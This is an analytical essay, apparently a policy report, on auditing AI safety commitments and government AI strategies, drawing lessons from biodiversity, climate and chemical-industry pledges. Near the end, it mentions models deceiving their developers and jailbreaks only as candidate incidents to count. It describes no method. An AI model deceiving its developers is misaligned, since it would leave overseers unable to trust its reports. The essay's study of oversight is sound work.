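The external auditor under the Accord must assess whether a company's controls and monitoring "are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This test is in one respect better than the one in Illinois, because a filter that a company installed exactly as promised, but that attackers easily get past, would satisfy a compliance auditor and fail this test. However, the company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a filter meant to stop only casual misuse can pass even if experts easily bypass it.

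Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories didn't create a common auditor or agree on a testing method, though they plan to meet regularly to develop standards. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, so outsiders may never learn what an auditor found, or even whether a company has hired one. The Accord does at least specify who judges compliance, which the White House commitments of 2023 did not. Its signatories also accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

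### Measurable tiers and forecasts in Europe

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further than any of the American texts in specifying what a company has to write. Developers can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that their model hasn't reached. They can use other criteria for risks that tiers don't suit.

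They also estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier their existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and they have to state their assumptions. The estimate partly solves a problem with if-then commitments, which set no date for judging whether the safeguards are on schedule. Suppose a company expects to reach its next tier between June and December 2027, and its safeguards need nine months of work. If it hasn't started by October 2026, a regulator can see that the safeguards may come too late.

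A company that reaches the tier in March 2027, earlier than it forecast, hasn't broken its word, because a forecast isn't a promise. But its models have improved faster than it expected, which is a good reason to ask for an earlier start next time. After several forecasts, a regulator could also check whether the company usually underestimates how fast its models improve, as weather services check their predictions of rain.

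Signatories must regularly assess whether they followed their frameworks and whether those frameworks are adequate for the risks. These two questions resemble those of a compliance audit and a performance audit, but the company answers both itself and reports to the EU's AI Office. The public may see only a summary. A requirement to be measurable also has little effect without enforcement, as xAI's failure to define boundaries between its risk tiers shows.

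### Reviews that companies invite

Some developers allow outside checks that no law requires. Anthropic's annual outside review of its procedures can show whether the company published a risk report on time, but not whether the report's conclusions are right.

METR, which had access to non-public material, examined the conclusions in Anthropic's February Risk Report and criticised one section. A reviewer who checked only whether Anthropic had written and published the report could have passed it. METR's review is public, so readers can weigh its objections against Anthropic's argument.

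Outsiders without such access can compare only what companies publish. The Midas Project tracks changes to safety policies, and suspected violations of them, on a website called Watchtower. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern in which companies seem to set aside a commitment when it conflicts with releasing a model. The group also objects that companies write the standards they are graded against.

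The second point is plainly true under SB 53. The first is harder to assess from public evidence. A company often has no reason to announce that it delayed a model to meet its commitments, but everyone can see a release that seems to break one, so a group that watches releases will tend to find more failures than successes. The Midas Project also campaigns for stricter standards. Its record is most useful as a list of cases for someone with access to investigate.

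### The reward for vague wording

Fining companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI could defend itself over GPT-5.3-Codex partly because its framework was unclear. If the framework had said "every model classed as High for cybersecurity will have these four safeguards before release", OpenAI could not have defended itself by arguing about autonomy.

The fine is probably a minor part of this incentive. If a company thinks a precise clause carries a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected cost is $100,000, which is tiny for a business with revenue of at least $500 million. Legal fees, bad headlines and accusations of misleading the public are likely to worry it more. All of these risks are lower for a company whose framework is too vague to break.

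Higher fines alone wouldn't help. With the $10 million maximum in the earlier version of SB 53, the expected cost of the same clause would be $1 million. The company could reduce that cost by trying harder to keep the promise, but changing "will" to "may" would be much cheaper. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, described SB 53 to Nolan as requiring companies to adopt a voluntary plan of their choice and be honest about it. On that description, a stricter penalty without a minimum standard would mainly punish companies that chose a demanding plan.

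One remedy is to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by law. A bill introduced in May in the New York State Senate (2026) would have the new state office set such standards to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. Regulators could start by requiring internal audits, named decision-makers and written reasons for skipping a test, none of which depends on new science. Good numerical thresholds would be harder to write while the science is so young. Another New York State Senate bill would provide for outside verifiers to check whether developers follow their own frameworks. This would make up for the missing audits, but without minimum standards the verifiers would have to check compliance with the same vague clauses.

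Courts could also discourage ambiguity. They often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, since that party could have written it more clearly. SB 53 doesn't include this rule, but a general clause requires courts to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes, so a judge might reach a similar result. An explicit rule would have given OpenAI a strong reason to clarify its framework before releasing the model.

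An easier change would be to require auditors to list the clauses they couldn't test. In Illinois, an auditor recommends improvements when a developer deviates from the requirements, but a developer can't deviate from a clause that lists only what it "may consider". A report stating that a developer complied with all 40 clauses of its framework, and that 25 of them were impossible to breach, would be much more informative than one stating only that it complied. Journalists and competitors could understand such a figure, and a developer could improve it only by making firmer promises.

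Legislators could also reduce the penalty when a company misses a precise target and promptly admits it. Anthropic reports delays openly in its Roadmap log, where a missed goal carries no fine. If the same admission could cost $1 million, Anthropic's lawyers would have good reason to advise against admitting the delay and against setting a date at all. A company that broke a clause and hid it should still pay the full penalty.

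## Audits of government AI strategies

Public auditors have already checked several government AI strategies. They can usually demand an agency's emails, drafts and minutes, so they are much better placed to assess a plan than outsiders who score companies from their websites. The strategies they have audited mostly concern how governments use AI or invest in it, so the audits are weak evidence about the catastrophic risks of frontier models. But they show how much someone with good access can learn about a plan that lacks measures or dates.

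Auditors of government AI strategies more often found that an agency had no detailed plan, or that nobody had the information needed to judge its plan, than that the agency had failed to carry out a plan.

### Ontario's strategy of November 2024

Ontario launched a strategy called "Industrialize Artificial Intelligence Across Ontario" in November 2024. Its four priorities are better services, AI skills among staff, shared technology and government-wide rules. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, a performance audit dated 12 May 2026, covers January to November 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, tested selected AI projects against the province's rules, read procurement files and compared the strategy with other governments' strategies.

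The auditors judged the ministry in charge of the strategy by nine criteria, including whether it had performance indicators with targets. The ministry's senior managers had accepted the criteria as suitable, so unlike a company scored on its White House commitments, they couldn't object that they had never agreed to them.

The strategy had objectives, overall goals and defined roles, but it lacked detailed initiatives, milestones, timelines, measurable outcomes, and metrics or targets for its success. The British strategy, by contrast, combines a ten-year vision with three-year plans that include specific activities and dates.

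The auditors therefore had no list of promised initiatives to check. They also began work only two months after the launch. The ministry could fairly have said it needed more time, but without a timeline nobody could tell how much.

### What the auditors could count

The auditors could still find out what government staff were doing. Between April and August 2025, 12,000 staff visited about 400 AI websites, and the auditors classed 244 of them, or about 60%, as unsafe. They relied on scores from Microsoft Defender, a security tool the ministry already used, and did not test the sites themselves. Defender scores websites from zero to ten, and the auditors counted five or lower as unsafe. The ministry therefore had the evidence before the auditors did, and it didn't need a strategy or a target to act on it.

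The 60% is a share of websites, not of visits, so it could be just as high if most staff used a few well-secured sites and a handful of people tried hundreds of obscure ones. The ministry also couldn't see whether staff had uploaded personal or sensitive information, so the audit established only that such data could have leaked.

In January 2024 the ministry began offering a voluntary course on using AI responsibly. By August 2025, 1,800 of its 55,000 staff (3%) had completed it, so at least 85% of the 12,000 staff who visited AI websites had not. This is clearly poor even without a target, because training everyone at that pace would take about 50 years. A target would matter more if 40% had completed it, since people could reasonably disagree about whether that was enough.

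The government has approved only one generative AI website, Microsoft Copilot Chat, which can keep the data staff enter inside the government's secure environment. The ministry tracked staff use of Copilot but set no target for it. From April to August 2025, Copilot accounted for about 6% of staff use of popular generative AI sites, and the other 94% was on unapproved sites. The auditors recommended setting targets for Copilot use and reporting the results to management monthly.

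A target for Copilot use alone could mislead, though. Suppose staff send 6 queries to Copilot for every 94 they send to unapproved sites, and a campaign raises the Copilot queries to 60. Copilot's share rises from 6% to 39%, but staff still send the same 94 risky queries. A limit on the use of unapproved sites would track the risk more closely.

Ontario's purchase of AI scribes, which write medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, shows that a numerical standard can give too little weight to what matters. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, scored bidders out of 530 points and required 371 to pass. It gave up to 159 points for a company's presence in Ontario and up to 20 for accurate notes. A bidder could score zero for accuracy, security and control of bias and still pass with up to 407 points. All 20 approved systems had made errors in a test with two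 simulated recordings, and 12 had recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but refused to give accuracy, security and control of bias more weight.

### The ministry's response

The ministry agreed with all five recommendations addressed to it. It reports that since the auditors finished their fieldwork, it has blocked high-risk AI websites and created performance indicators for Copilot, which now has about 23,000 users a month. The auditors have not verified these claims but plan to follow up after two years, presumably in 2028.

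The new Copilot figure can't be compared with the old one because it counts people, while the old one is a share of use. To find out whether things have improved, the auditors will need to recalculate the 6% and 3% figures and recount the 244 websites in the same way as before. The ministry also promised to add "clear priorities and action items" to its strategy and to set a timeline for reviewing it, but gave no date for either.

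### Plans that nobody had finished or approved

The US Defense Department's AI strategy, published in November 2023, required the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to write an implementation plan. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2024) found that the plan was still an unapproved draft in June 2024. The evaluation calls the plan overdue but gives no deadline.

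The AI office responded that it did have a plan. It had emailed implementation guidance to data leaders across the department, and it argued that this guidance needed no signature because the department had already approved the strategy. (Its letter dates the email to March 2023, almost eight months before the strategy, but the year is probably a mistake for 2024.) The two sides disagreed about whether a plan existed because they had different ideas of what counts as a plan.

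The Australian Taxation Office endorsed a strategy for automation and AI in October 2022, two years after starting work on it. The strategy didn't explain how the office would implement it, although the committee overseeing its development had asked about this several times. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), the tax office gave the auditors an implementation plan dated January 2024 in July of that year, and the auditors found no evidence that anyone had approved it.

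The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security found that the department had also done a lot of work on AI governance without a formal plan to implement its strategy, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that the inspector general identified 20 areas for improvement.

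Some governments had no approved AI strategy to implement. For EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), 12 national audit offices, led by Israel's, compared their countries between May 2024 and December 2025. Six of the countries (Estonia, France, Italy, Poland, Romania and Switzerland) had approved a dedicated AI strategy. Lithuania had drafted one in 2019, but its government never approved it.

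Counting approved AI strategies is a poor way to measure how much governments are doing about AI, because some governments without a strategy are still working on it. Latvia, North Macedonia and Slovakia had included AI in broader digital strategies, and Israel was working through a separate initiative.

### Duties left undone

The auditors found their clearest evidence of neglect in specific duties rather than broad strategies. The Australian tax office's own rules required an ethics assessment for its AI models, but in August 2024, 74% of the models in use had no completed assessment. To establish this, the auditors needed only a list of the models and the file for each one. The rule didn't need a numerical target because it covered every model, which implies a target of 100%.

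Through their access to internal records, the auditors learned that the tax office's ethics team had asked its data science team in December 2023 and February 2024 about assessing the models that check claims for work-related expenses, and had received no reply. The office completed a data ethics assessment of these models in December 2024, more than three years after it deployed the first of them.

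But auditors can only demand records that an agency has kept. In September 2024 the tax office told the auditors that it had disclosed all its uses of AI. A month later it told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI to process 36 million documents. In January 2025 it added that it was using commercial software with AI to analyse large amounts of data. The office had no central inventory of its AI, so it may have overlooked these uses.

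The Ontario government's AI rules require testing on representative data but set no minimum number of people. The province was preparing a service that uses facial recognition to verify citizens' identities, and one of the vendor's tests covered only 214 people. The vendor itself called this group "too small" in its report, so the auditors could easily find that the test did not meet the requirement. If the test had covered 2,000 people, the ministry could have argued that this was enough.

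A date made another failure easy to identify. The Defense Department's AI office was supposed to help issue a directive by 1 June 2022 defining its responsibilities, but two years later the directive was still a draft. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four organisations that the AI office had replaced, and the new drafts dealt with only six of those documents. The Australian tax office also moved the expected completion of its AI policy from 2024 to December 2025.

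### Effects that nobody could measure

The Australian tax office's AI strategy set out a vision that the office would be "a leader" in ethical and useful AI by 2030. The office began monthly reports on the strategy's implementation in February 2024, but the Australian National Audit Office found that it had no way to measure whether the strategy was effective. Without such a measure, nobody will be able to check in 2030 whether the office has achieved its vision.

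When the office designed its models for work-related expenses, it compared one of them with an older method as a baseline. The model was 19 percentage points better at identifying taxpayers whose claims broke the rules. Once the models were in use, the office's regular reports left out the baseline, so they no longer showed what difference the models made.

EUROSAI found similar gaps across Europe. Many governments reported that AI had made them more productive, but they did not consistently monitor or evaluate their projects. Where they had indicators, these often covered efficiency but neglected quality and risk. An agency could truthfully report that AI had halved its processing time for applications without knowing whether it now makes more mistakes. Fewer than half the countries had a clearly defined AI budget, so it was also hard to tell whether they were funding their priorities. These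 findings rely partly on governments' answers to auditors' questions, and some audit offices could not get answers to every question.

The European Union set numerical, dated targets, but mostly for spending. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) examined the EU's plans for AI research and industry. The European Commission had promised to spend €1.5 billion on AI research in 2018–2020 and €1 billion a year in 2021–2027. It met the first target. It then fell €600 million short because its new research programme started late, according to Science|Business's *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). The auditors could calculate this shortfall only because the Commission had set a figure.

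However, the Commission had set no targets for what the money should achieve and had no system for regularly checking the results. It could meet its spending target and still not know how much the research had helped European AI. The EU also wanted public and private investment to total €20 billion a year, but it wasn't clear how much each member state should contribute. If the EU misses this target, it will be hard to tell which governments fell short.

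The EU has a better target for business use of AI, which is for 75% of firms to use it by 2030, compared with 8% in 2021. This target has a baseline, an indicator and a date, so anyone can work out that the share must rise by about 7.4 percentage points a year. But it measures only adoption, so the EU could reach it with unsafe systems.

### Which findings need a target

The table shows what the auditors needed for their main findings.

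| Finding | Kind | Did auditors need a measurable target? |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario's strategy lacked detailed initiatives and timelines | No detailed plan existed | No, only a list of what a strategy should contain |
| The US Defense Department's implementation plan was still a draft | No approved plan existed | No, only agreement on what counts as a plan |
| 74% of the Australian tax office's AI models had no completed ethics assessment | Not carried out | No, only a rule and the office's files |
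| The US Defense Department's directive was two years late | Not carried out | No, only a date |
| EU spending on AI was €600 million short | Not carried out | Yes |
| The Australian tax office couldn't measure its strategy's effectiveness | No one could tell | No, but the office needs an indicator to measure it |
| Ontario couldn't tell whether staff used Copilot enough | No one could tell | No, but the ministry needs a target to judge this |

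Of these findings, only the EU shortfall depended on a measurable target. Auditors don't need a target to find that a plan is missing or a duty has been ignored, as long as the requirement is specific enough to check. They can also find that no one can tell whether a strategy works, because the strategy has no measure of success.

But this last kind of finding covers how an agency manages its work and doesn't show whether the work did any good. To show that, the agency needs an indicator and usually a baseline from before the work began. An auditor who arrives two years later can recommend an indicator but may be unable to reconstruct the baseline. The Australian audit cost about A$893,000, and much of that money paid for a description of information the tax office should have been collecting anyway.

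### Whether agencies acted on the recommendations

None of these auditors appears to have published a follow-up audit yet. The Australian tax office agreed to all seven recommendations, including one to measure and evaluate its AI strategy. The Australian National Audit Office's *Data governance in the Australian Taxation Office* lists a related subject that it "could examine", but this is only a possible audit and not a check on those recommendations.

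The best evidence of action comes from the US Defense Department. Its AI office gave the inspector general a final implementation plan shortly before the report appeared, and the inspector general closed the recommendation that called for it. Federal News Network later reported that the office had also completed the overdue directive. Another recommendation required both that directive and a more detailed instruction, so the directive alone would not close it. Closing a recommendation shows only that a document exists, and the inspector general would have to check again to find out whether anyone follows the plan.

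The EU member states' governments responded in the Council of the European Union's *European Court of Auditors Special Report No 08/2024* (2024), adopted in November. The Council agreed that AI research needs measurable performance targets and indicators, but did not want them to create extra burdens for the people running the projects or for member states. This condition is reasonable, but it could become an excuse for choosing indicators that are easy to collect.

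The audits may have pushed agencies to act. The inspector general observed that the Defense Department's AI office worked harder on its policies after the evaluation began, and the Australian tax office completed the overdue ethics assessment about two months before the auditors reported. Both agencies might have acted anyway, but an approaching audit report gives an agency a deadline that its strategy may lack.

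Auditors could make more use of deadlines. The US inspector general asked the AI office to report within 90 days on its remaining work. Ontario's auditor general criticised a strategy for lacking timelines, but set no deadline for completing any of the audit's ten recommendations.

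## Evidence from biodiversity, climate and chemical-safety pledges

Auditors can establish whether an agency met a target, but it is much harder to tell whether setting the target made the agency do more. That requires statistical evidence, and AI commitments are too recent and too few to provide it. Suppose organisations keep 80% of their precise commitments and 60% of their vague ones, and that a researcher can reliably judge whether the vague ones were kept. The researcher would still need about 80 commitments of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Anthropic's Roadmap has had twelve goals, of which only seven have a result. Environmental pledges have a longer record and cover many more organisations.

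### The wording of the Aichi targets

The members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, set 20 goals for 2011–2020, the Aichi Biodiversity Targets. Most targets have several parts, called elements, 54 in all. In *Relating characteristics of global biodiversity targets to reported progress*, Green, Buchanan and colleagues (2019) tested whether the world had made more progress on the better-worded elements.

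The researchers invited 441 people who knew the targets well, and 49 took part. These experts scored elements of the targets from 0 to 10 on six criteria adapted from SMART, including whether an element was measurable, realistic and unambiguous. Between 20 and 34 experts scored each element, and the researchers compared the median scores with ratings of progress from two global assessments, one published in 2014 and one still in draft in 2018.

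The table shows the factor by which the odds of a higher progress rating rose with each extra point on a criterion. These factors are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients, and a factor of 1 would mean no relationship.

| Criterion | 2014 assessment | 2018 draft | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 8.1 | 17.9 | In both |
| Scalable (usable nationally as well as globally) | 4.5 | 7.5 | In the 2018 draft only |
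| Unambiguous | 3.0 | 3.5 | In both |
| Measurable | 2.5 | 2.6 | In both |
| Specific | 2.4 | 2.2 | Just short in both |
| Ambitious | 0.5 | 0.4 | In neither |

If an element has an even chance of a higher rating, a similar element that scores one point more for measurability has a chance of about 71% (odds of 2.5 to 1). But the estimate is very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio in the 2014 assessment runs from 1.1 (almost no relationship) to 5.6. The 2018 data for "specific" and "unambiguous" also violated an assumption of the model, and a different model found significant relationships for both.

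These results support the advice to write clear, measurable targets, but they don't show that the wording caused the progress. The researchers tested each criterion separately, although many of the scores rose and fell together. Progress was by far most strongly related to realism, and a task that is easy to do is often easy to count. For example, a government can create a nature reserve and measure its area within a year, while reducing the damage from farming is harder both to do and to measure. Green and colleagues think governments may find it easier to turn a clear target into policy, which is plausible, but they didn't test this.

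The experts also gave their scores in January 2018, more than three years after the first progress ratings appeared, so an expert who knew that a target was on track may have been more inclined to call it realistic.

The measure of progress is imperfect because governments report to the Convention on their own progress, and Green and colleagues relied on other people's global ratings instead of measuring progress themselves. Clear wording matters more than the study found if vague targets let governments exaggerate their progress, and less if work on vague targets goes unrecorded because nobody knows what to count. The researchers also had to leave out elements that the assessments had too little data to rate, three in 2014 and nine in 2018, so the study can't show what happens to the least measurable targets.

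The study also cannot show whether dates help, because every Aichi target had one. Progress on most of the targets was insufficient by the time of the study, so having a date was not enough. None of the six criteria covers who has to deliver a target, although the A in Doran's original SMART criteria stood for "assignable".

### Protected land in the wrong places

Target 11 called on governments to protect 17% of the world's land by 2020, in areas that were important for wildlife, well managed, well connected and representative of different ecosystems. The experts considered the area requirement much more SMART than the requirements about quality. Governments were on track to protect enough land but unlikely to meet the other requirements.

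The easiest way for a government to raise the percentage of land it protects is to choose land that nobody wants to farm or build on. Green and colleagues cite research that many protected areas are in remote mountains under little pressure, and that they often miss the places where threatened species live. This is an example of Goodhart's law, even though the government isn't cheating and the land really is protected.

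An AI developer could do the same by promising to have outsiders test 17 of its next 20 models, then leaving out the three most capable. The remedy is to keep the number, since without it governments might have protected less land, and to add a separate measure for what the pledge describes in words, such as the share of threatened species whose main habitat is protected.

Vague terms also delayed the work. Target 11 let governments count "other effective area-based conservation measures" as well as formal reserves, but the term had no definition until 2018, so for most of the decade governments couldn't work out how much of their land already qualified.

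### Emissions targets that expired in 2020

Companies' climate targets are a better test of what happens when a deadline arrives. Jones (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed a climate target in 2025, and considers many of these targets at risk.

Finnair, the Finnish national airline, had a target for 2020, but when the year came, its financial statements didn't mention the target, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). By then Finnair had new targets of roughly halving its emissions by 2025 and reaching net zero by 2045.

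In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang looked for the results of 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. The study later appeared in *Nature Climate Change*.

| Result | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8% |
| No result that the researchers could find | 320 | 31% |

Among the companies with a known result, 88% succeeded. The true rate could be anywhere from 61%, if every company in the last row missed its target, to 92%, if all of them met it. It is probably closer to 61%, because a company that met its target would usually have no reason to hide this. Counting only the published results therefore probably overstates the success rate.

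Even the 61% figure doesn't show that the targets achieved much. Richard Heede, quoted by Columbia News Service, calls such commitments "often modest", and the pandemic probably helped some companies by cutting travel and production in the final year.

The companies that missed their targets were rarely open about it. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports from 78 of the 88. In 26 of these reports, the company acknowledged that it hadn't fully reached the target, and only 16 used words such as "missing" or "fail to achieve". None of the 88 issued a press release about its failure, but the researchers found 12 press releases about targets that companies had met.

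Journalists covered only three of the 88 failures, and in all three cases the company had already admitted the failure in its own report. The researchers found no coverage of the 320 targets that had disappeared.

The researchers also found no significant change after the failures in the companies' share prices, trading volumes, tone of press coverage, number of environmental proposals from shareholders or environmental scores from rating agencies. Investors may not care about missed climate targets, but the study can't establish this, because investors can't react to failures they never hear about. With only 88 failures in the sample, the study could also have missed a small effect.

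When the companies first announced these targets, however, the tone of press coverage and their environmental scores improved significantly, according to Lu (2025). A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target and later say nothing about the outcome, which gives it a stronger reason to set targets than to meet them.

With a deadline, outsiders know when to check a pledge, but someone still has to do it. This is easier for AI than for climate. Only twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, so METR could name those that had published no framework, whereas nobody was likely to notice one missing climate target among more than a thousand.

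Lu and colleagues suggest that companies announce when they will report whether they met a target, as they already do for earnings. Anthropic's Roadmap would benefit from this because it sets dates for its goals but not for grading them. A company that had promised to report on 15 October could not stay silent about a missed goal without also breaking that promise.

### A chemical code without sanctions

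In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. In 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but no required level of emissions.

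Companies had to carry out "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but could decide what to reduce and by how much. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the code, but had not expelled any by the time of the study, published in 2000.

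King and Lenox could study the results because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government, whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. They used reports from 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, for 1987 to 1996. They estimated the emissions expected from each plant given its size and type of product, then measured how far its reported emissions were above or below that level.

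Suppose plants of a certain size and type normally emit 100 units, and one of them emits 130. The next year it emits 120, but the norm has fallen to 90. Its owner can truthfully report a cut of 10 units, although the plant is still 30 units above the norm and has only kept pace with the others.

By this measure, the companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. The finding of slower improvement is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. They are more confident that membership didn't speed up improvement.

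A comparison with the years before the programme leads to a similar conclusion. After 1990, non-members' annual cuts in total emissions grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' grew by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted public pressure from members to non-members, which would mean it protected members without doing much to improve their conduct.

The study has limits. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so seemed to pollute more than they did. The code also covered areas that emissions don't measure, such as emergency preparation, where members may have improved more.

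Across the whole industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half during the period. If there had been no data on non-members, the trade association could have presented this fall as proof that Responsible Care worked. The scores for the White House commitments lack such a comparison because they cover only companies that signed.

An industry representative said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modernised system had since replaced Responsible Care's old codes, and that a new security programme was mandatory and checked by third parties. King later said in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes usually have an outside force behind them, such as campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and an impartial check on compliance.

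### The 33/50 programme and its disputed success

In the same years, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a voluntary programme that did have numerical, dated targets. According to EPA's *The 33/50 Program*, it aimed to cut national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. In its final report, the EPA (1999) reported that the programme had exceeded its goals and had reached the 50% cut in 1994, a year early.

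This target had a baseline, an indicator and a deadline, and mandatory reports provided the evidence, so outsiders could agree that emissions had halved. They still disagree about whether the programme caused much of the reduction.

Part of the doubt comes from the baseline. The EPA launched the programme in 1991 but measured progress from 1988, so it counted cuts that companies had made before it invited them to join. According to the EPA, the total had already fallen from 1.4 billion pounds to 1.3 billion by 1989. On these rounded figures, that was about a seventh of the reduction needed by 1995. Governments were also phasing out two of the chemicals because they damage the ozone layer.

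Researchers have to compare participants with similar non-participants to estimate the programme's effect. If participants cut their emissions from 100 to 50 units and non-participants cut theirs from 100 to 55, the programme probably accounts for only 5 units of the participants' 50-unit cut.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, made such a comparison for 2,034 plants owned by companies that had joined the programme. Only some of the plants had made their own commitment to it. They found that these plants' commitments did not explain the fall in their emissions, which seemed to have other causes.

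Comparing plants mostly excludes the effect of publicity, because a company got good publicity for joining but an individual plant gained little extra from making its own commitment. A serious drawback is that if a company joined and then told all its plants to cut emissions, those without their own commitment would improve too, and the comparison would miss that part of the programme's effect.

Vidovic and Khanna report that Bi and Khanna, who included plants whose parent companies had never joined, did find that participation was associated with a significant fall in emissions. Gamper-Rabindran's results agree with Vidovic and Khanna's. Earlier studies that compared whole companies had mixed results. The programme may well have had some effect, but the evidence doesn't justify crediting it with the whole reduction.

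Comparing Responsible Care with 33/50 isn't a clean test of vague pledges against precise ones, because 33/50's targets of 33% and 50% were national. The EPA didn't require any company to set a number of its own, and a company could drop out without a penalty. If emissions had fallen by only 40%, nobody could have said which companies were to blame. The same problem would arise if the European Union missed its goal for public and private investment in AI.

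### Differences between pollution and AI risk

The American emissions register is the most useful thing AI policymakers could borrow from these studies. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because non-members had to report the same chemicals in the same way as members, and they warn that such a study would be "almost impossible" in many industries. California requires safety summaries from AI developers, but these don't include a common test, so they can't be used for this kind of comparison. An independent body could fill part of the gap by attacking every major developer's safeguards with the same methods each year, whether or not the developer had signed a commitment. The results would show whether signatories improved faster than other developers.

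It would be much harder to find an AI safety counterpart to the pound of emissions. Even pounds of different chemicals can't simply be added together, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They counted one pound of arsenic as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, because those are the amounts a company may spill before it has to take emergency action. Other toxicity scales agreed only loosely with this one, but King and Lenox's findings didn't change when they tried one of the others.

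Researchers have no agreed list of which incidents to count when measuring severe AI risk, or of how much each should count. They could count successful jailbreaks, thefts of model weights or cases in which a model deceived its developers. But it is unclear how many jailbreaks are as bad as one theft, and the answer would depend on the model. The seriousness of the same kind of incident also changes over time. A pound of benzene released in 1995 is as toxic as one released in 1988, but a jailbreak of a 2026 model can give an attacker much more dangerous help than a jailbreak of a 2023 model.

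Biodiversity is closer to AI safety in this respect, because neither has a single unit of measurement. Green and colleagues had to rely on expert ratings, and their evidence about cause and effect is weaker than the chemical studies'. Researchers who grade AI companies' safety efforts will probably face the same limitation. They can still use counts for narrower objectives, such as resistance to a given set of attacks, as long as nobody mistakes a count for a measure of total risk.

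Catastrophes are also too rare to measure progress by. King and Lenox left major accidents out of their study for this reason, although Bhopal had prompted the programme, and used routine emissions instead. AI has no routinely measured output that is known to rise and fall with the risk of catastrophe, so outsiders may have only the absence of disasters as evidence. That evidence is very weak, because a company could easily go ten years without a catastrophe at very different levels of risk. The chance of doing so is 60% (0.95¹⁰) if the risk is 5% a year and 99% if it is 0.1% a year.
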